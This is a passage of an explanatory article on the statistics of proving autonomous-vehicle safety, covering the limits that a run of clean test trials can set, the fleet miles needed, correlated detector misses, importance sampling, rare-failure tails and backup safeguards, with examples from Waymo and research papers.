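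| Cars | Published outfit | Hidden outfits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed before the test | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Designed after the test | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

Judging by the older cars, the hidden outfits account for about 10 points of the gap. The other 25 points would be a sign of tuning. The newer cars would still be much better than the older ones, because they avoid the dummy twice as often in outfits their makers had not seen. But the 95% would greatly overstate how well they protect people in other clothes.

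## What a run of passes says about rare failures

A car that never touches the dummy in an official test may still have a fault that appears once in a thousand encounters. A clean record is evidence against such a fault, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and how testers chose them.

### The limit after n clean trials

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing each trial, and no trial affects another. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually stop blaming luck when its probability falls below 5%, so the highest failure probability still compatible with n passes satisfies:

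(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is above about 30, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure probability | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% |

After five passes in five trials, the true failure probability could be anywhere from zero to the 45% limit, so the limit is not an estimate of that probability. The 95% confidence describes the method. If a car failed 45% of the time, about one tester in 20 would still see five passes in a row.

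Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because none of a few patients came to harm. In their example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can say with 90% confidence only that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

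Braking tests are often about as small. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its simulated pedestrian encounters, which would put its failure probability below 11% if the team had drawn the encounters at random. For the four encounters with the construction worker, the upper limit is 53%. Even passing all seven attempts in the carmakers' proposal for the US rule would only show that the failure probability is below 35%.

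Each failure raises the number of trials needed. To show a failure probability below 5%, testers need 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two. They can't dismiss a failed run as a fluke and keep the smaller target.

### Counting miles instead of trials

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, a US research organisation. They treated each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing a rate no higher than that takes:

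n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so testing for them takes far fewer miles: 3.9 million without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

A good fleet could easily fail the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without one. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time. Testers can allow for some deaths by requiring more miles. To show a rate no worse than the human one, a fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death, or about 1.6 billion with ten.

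Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, which is useful when a fleet is much safer than human drivers. The objection doesn't affect the 11 billion estimate, though, because the fleet would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

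Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo (2026), the largest US robotaxi operator, reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, although 11 billion would take 53 years. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Reaching 275 million would satisfy the formula only if nobody had died in a crash that counts as a failure.

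Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their rate of more common crashes with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference is weaker evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to detect a person in an unusual coat.

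The human death rate used as a benchmark also varies by time and place. Kalra and Paddock give a US rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) gives one death per 226 million km in Germany, where the same test would therefore take about 680 million km, or 420 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) adds that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk driving.

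### Ten frames of the same coat

The formula assumes independent trials, meaning that the result of one does not affect the probability of any result in the next. Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. If a detector with 90% recall missed people independently in each frame, the probability that it would miss a given person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

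But misses come in runs, just as false alarms do, because their cause often lasts longer than a frame. Suppose that one person in 20 wears a coat that the detector never recognises, and that it misses everyone else in a random 5.3% of frames. Its miss rate over all frames is the same as before:

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5.3% ≈ 10%

Yet this detector misses one person in 20 in all ten frames. Both detectors have the same recall per frame, so testers should also report how many people each detector misses for the whole time the car has to brake. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows similar failures caused by the background. One detector missed a person next to a light pole, and another miss occurred in front of a dark vehicle. The pole and the vehicle are still there in the next frame, so the detector may fail again.

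Testers therefore have to decide what counts as one trial. The choice makes a huge difference for SMIRK's final test set, in which three human figures walked through the same scenes. If the detector had missed nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been:

| Counted as one trial | Trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 208,884 | 0.0014% |
| A walk | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| A human figure | 3 | 63% |

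Counting each walk as a trial makes sense for predicting how the detector would handle the same three figures on new walks, but the test contains only three trials for predicting how it would handle a person and clothes it has never seen.

Cars in a fleet aren't independent either, because they run the same software. A power cut can also put hundreds of them in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Koopman warns that this could overwhelm the remote staff the cars contact for help.

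### New roads and new software

A clean safety record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was earned. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, and it has offered passengers freeway trips in California only since November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a year later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, though nobody was hurt. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, but presumably mostly on other roads, so their record gave little evidence of how they would handle freeway roadworks.

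Testers can set a separate limit for each condition, as Taylor and colleagues did for each kind of weather, but each condition then needs its own trials. To show a failure probability below 1% in each of the 1,024 combinations of ten conditions, testers would need 299 trials per combination, or about 306,000 in total, all without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. If a company whose cars drive 4 million miles a week updated the software weekly, each version would drive only 4 million miles. A week without a death would show only that the rate is below 75 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 69 times the human rate.

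Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on earlier safe hours. Koopman says more cautiously that each update "potentially" does so. Koopman's version seems more reasonable, because a small update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, and the old miles are then still some evidence, though nobody knows how much. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult for the same reason.

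Replaying recorded scenes on every new version, as Uber did after Tempe, would not reveal faults that an update has introduced in other scenes.

### Turning a hard test into a failure rate

Drawing trials at random from ordinary driving gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that such testing may use nearly all its trials on safe cases and observe too few failures to estimate their probability. Testers who choose difficult cases find faults faster, but the share of cases failed then depends mainly on how they chose them, as with the CODA images.

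Importance sampling combines the two approaches. Testers run the difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = share of the case in ordinary use / share of the case in the test

Suppose that one night-time encounter in 10,000 involves a person in reflective work clothing on an unlit road, and that a car fails 20% of these encounters and no others. Its true failure rate is one in 50,000. Testers run 1,000 simulated encounters and use the work clothing in half of them:

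| Encounter | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective work clothing, no street lighting | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 500 | 100 | 0.02 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | 1.9998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The car failed 10% of the runs. The weighted total gives the rate in use:

0.02 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

Ordinary random testing would need about 5 million encounters to produce 100 failures and a similarly precise estimate. Needing fewer encounters depends on knowing how common the clothing is. If the clothing actually appears in one encounter in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

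The 500 other encounters produced no failures, but by the 3/n rule their failure probability could be as high as 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimated total. One failure among them would have added almost two weighted failures and raised the estimate about a hundredfold. Importance sampling has therefore measured the known danger precisely but has not shown that the rest of the driving is safe.

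*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies adaptive importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its trained detector, in simulation. In adaptive sampling, the results of earlier runs determine which conditions are sampled more often, so testers don't have to guess all the dangerous ones in advance. The method can still miss a small region of failure if no early run comes near it.

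### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are also hard to eliminate through training. Liu and Feng named this problem in their 2024 paper, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Driving involves so many variables, and dangerous events are so rare, that most of the available data contain very little information about those events. Ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but existing methods for unbalanced training data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

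Liu and Feng express the difficulty mathematically. A training procedure repeatedly estimates how to adjust the model from a batch of examples. Suppose that only a share s of the examples is safety-critical, and that the ordinary ones add random noise but, on average, no useful adjustment. Under some further simplifying assumptions, using all the examples instead of only the critical ones increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least:

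10^r, where r = −log₁₀(s)

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Discarding the ordinary examples would help, but developers must first identify the critical ones. For a detector, this may mean finding a whole sequence of errors, because a wrong label in one frame often does no harm.

The problem gets worse as the system improves, because a better car has fewer dangerous moments for developers to learn from, and testers need more miles to measure its failure rate.

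Importance sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of testing for rare failures. Liu and Feng report that in complex traffic its estimates can vary so much that the method becomes very inefficient. Many existing methods are therefore limited to short scenes with few moving objects.

### When most of the risk is in cases nobody listed

Koopman's 2018 talk explains why fixing every fault found in testing might hardly improve safety. He imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. One car's surprises come from 100 kinds of event and the other's from 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and the developers fix every kind they see:

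| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between events of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than before | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of rare failure, each appears about ten times and the developers can fix almost all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, they make about 1,000 repairs and the car is only 1% better. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeated driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe. The car would also have to notice when it meets something new and respond safely.

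Liu and Feng argue that it isn't essential whether the rare events form a long tail like this, because rarity itself is the difficulty. They are right about measuring the overall failure rate. Both of Koopman's cars have the same rate before the repairs, and testers need the same number of miles to measure it. But the shape of the distribution largely determines whether the repairs help. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and real traffic probably has some common surprises and many rare ones.

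Safety standards can add to the problem by directing attention to known dangers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the terminology of current standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards. A developer could deal with every identified hazard while most of the remaining risk came from events nobody had identified.

### What testers say they lack

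People who test these systems also complain about missing cases. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 testers and researchers, 59% of them from research institutes. Of the responses to the follow-up questions, 58.9% mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases, more than any other problem with testing a single vehicle. About half mentioned the gap between simulation and real driving.

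The percentages fit 43 of 73 follow-up responses, so they don't mean that 59 of the 100 participants raised the problem. The paper puts the number of people in that stage at 27, so some may have answered more than once. Many of the questions also asked directly about shortcomings. In the main survey, 79% gave a positive rating to current tests of perception, the part of the system that includes the detector.

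Most of the missing cases that respondents described combined familiar conditions. One respondent wanted a test in which a car driving fast through fog at night meets a black animal, and another wanted one in which pedestrians step out suddenly in a blizzard. Testers can already build both in a simulator, though perhaps not realistically. Koopman's argument is about cases that no survey respondent would think of.

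### Reducing the risk from unlisted cases

Faster simulation helps most with finding combinations of known objects and movements that nobody has listed. In earlier work, Liu and Feng trained the vehicles around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres, using only data from safety-critical moments. This kind of method can find a sequence of movements that no engineer wrote down, but it can't produce a kind of object that nobody has modelled. Koopman notes that simulation and closed-course tests both cover only what somebody has thought of.

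A second safeguard can protect people even when developers don't know why the first will fail. Koopman describes a "doer/checker" design, in which a simple conventional program checks the complex trained program's actions and makes the car respond safely if those actions cross a set limit. To protect pedestrians, the checker could brake for anything solid that lidar detects in the car's path.

Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the lidar check fails for one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail for one person in 100,000. Testers could support limits of this size with about 3,000 clean trials of the detector and 300 of the check, instead of 300,000 of the two together. But if a tenth of the detector's misses happen in fog so thick that the lidar check always fails too, the combined rate is:

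0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

That is about one person in 9,000, or eleven times the rate expected if the failures were independent. Testers should therefore try the check on cases the detector misses as well as on ordinary ones.

Remote staff are another safeguard, but Koopman stresses that the car must first detect when it needs help, and an overconfident detector won't trigger a request.

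Developers can also keep looking for new cases after release. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests reporting unusual situations and responding to near misses before a similar case causes a serious loss. A company relying on this approach would have to show that a single cause is unlikely to trigger many failures before the company has time to react.

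Incidents at roadworks in May 2026 led Waymo to pause freeway rides and make corrections before anyone was injured. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but its cars still entered closures in November. A short run without incidents is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. If the cars had been entering one in every 1,000 closures, they would have had to handle about 3,000 in a row correctly to show that the rate had fallen.

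A company can also estimate how often new kinds of case are still appearing. The Good–Turing method, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, uses the cases that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all surprises recorded

If a fleet records 200 dangerous surprises and 60 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 30%. In Koopman's example, two cars each have 1,000 surprises. For the car with 100,000 possible kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the chance would be about 99%. For the car with 100 kinds, it would be close to zero. The calculation would therefore show that the second car's developers should expect their repairs to work, which the number of surprises alone would not.

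The result depends on how finely people sort the events. "Person carrying a mattress" and "person carrying a door" could be two kinds or one, so a company should fix its categories before it counts. The log must also include surprises that the car did not detect, such as an unseen pedestrian whom it happened not to hit. To find these, developers would have to have people or a different detector check a random sample of ordinary recordings.
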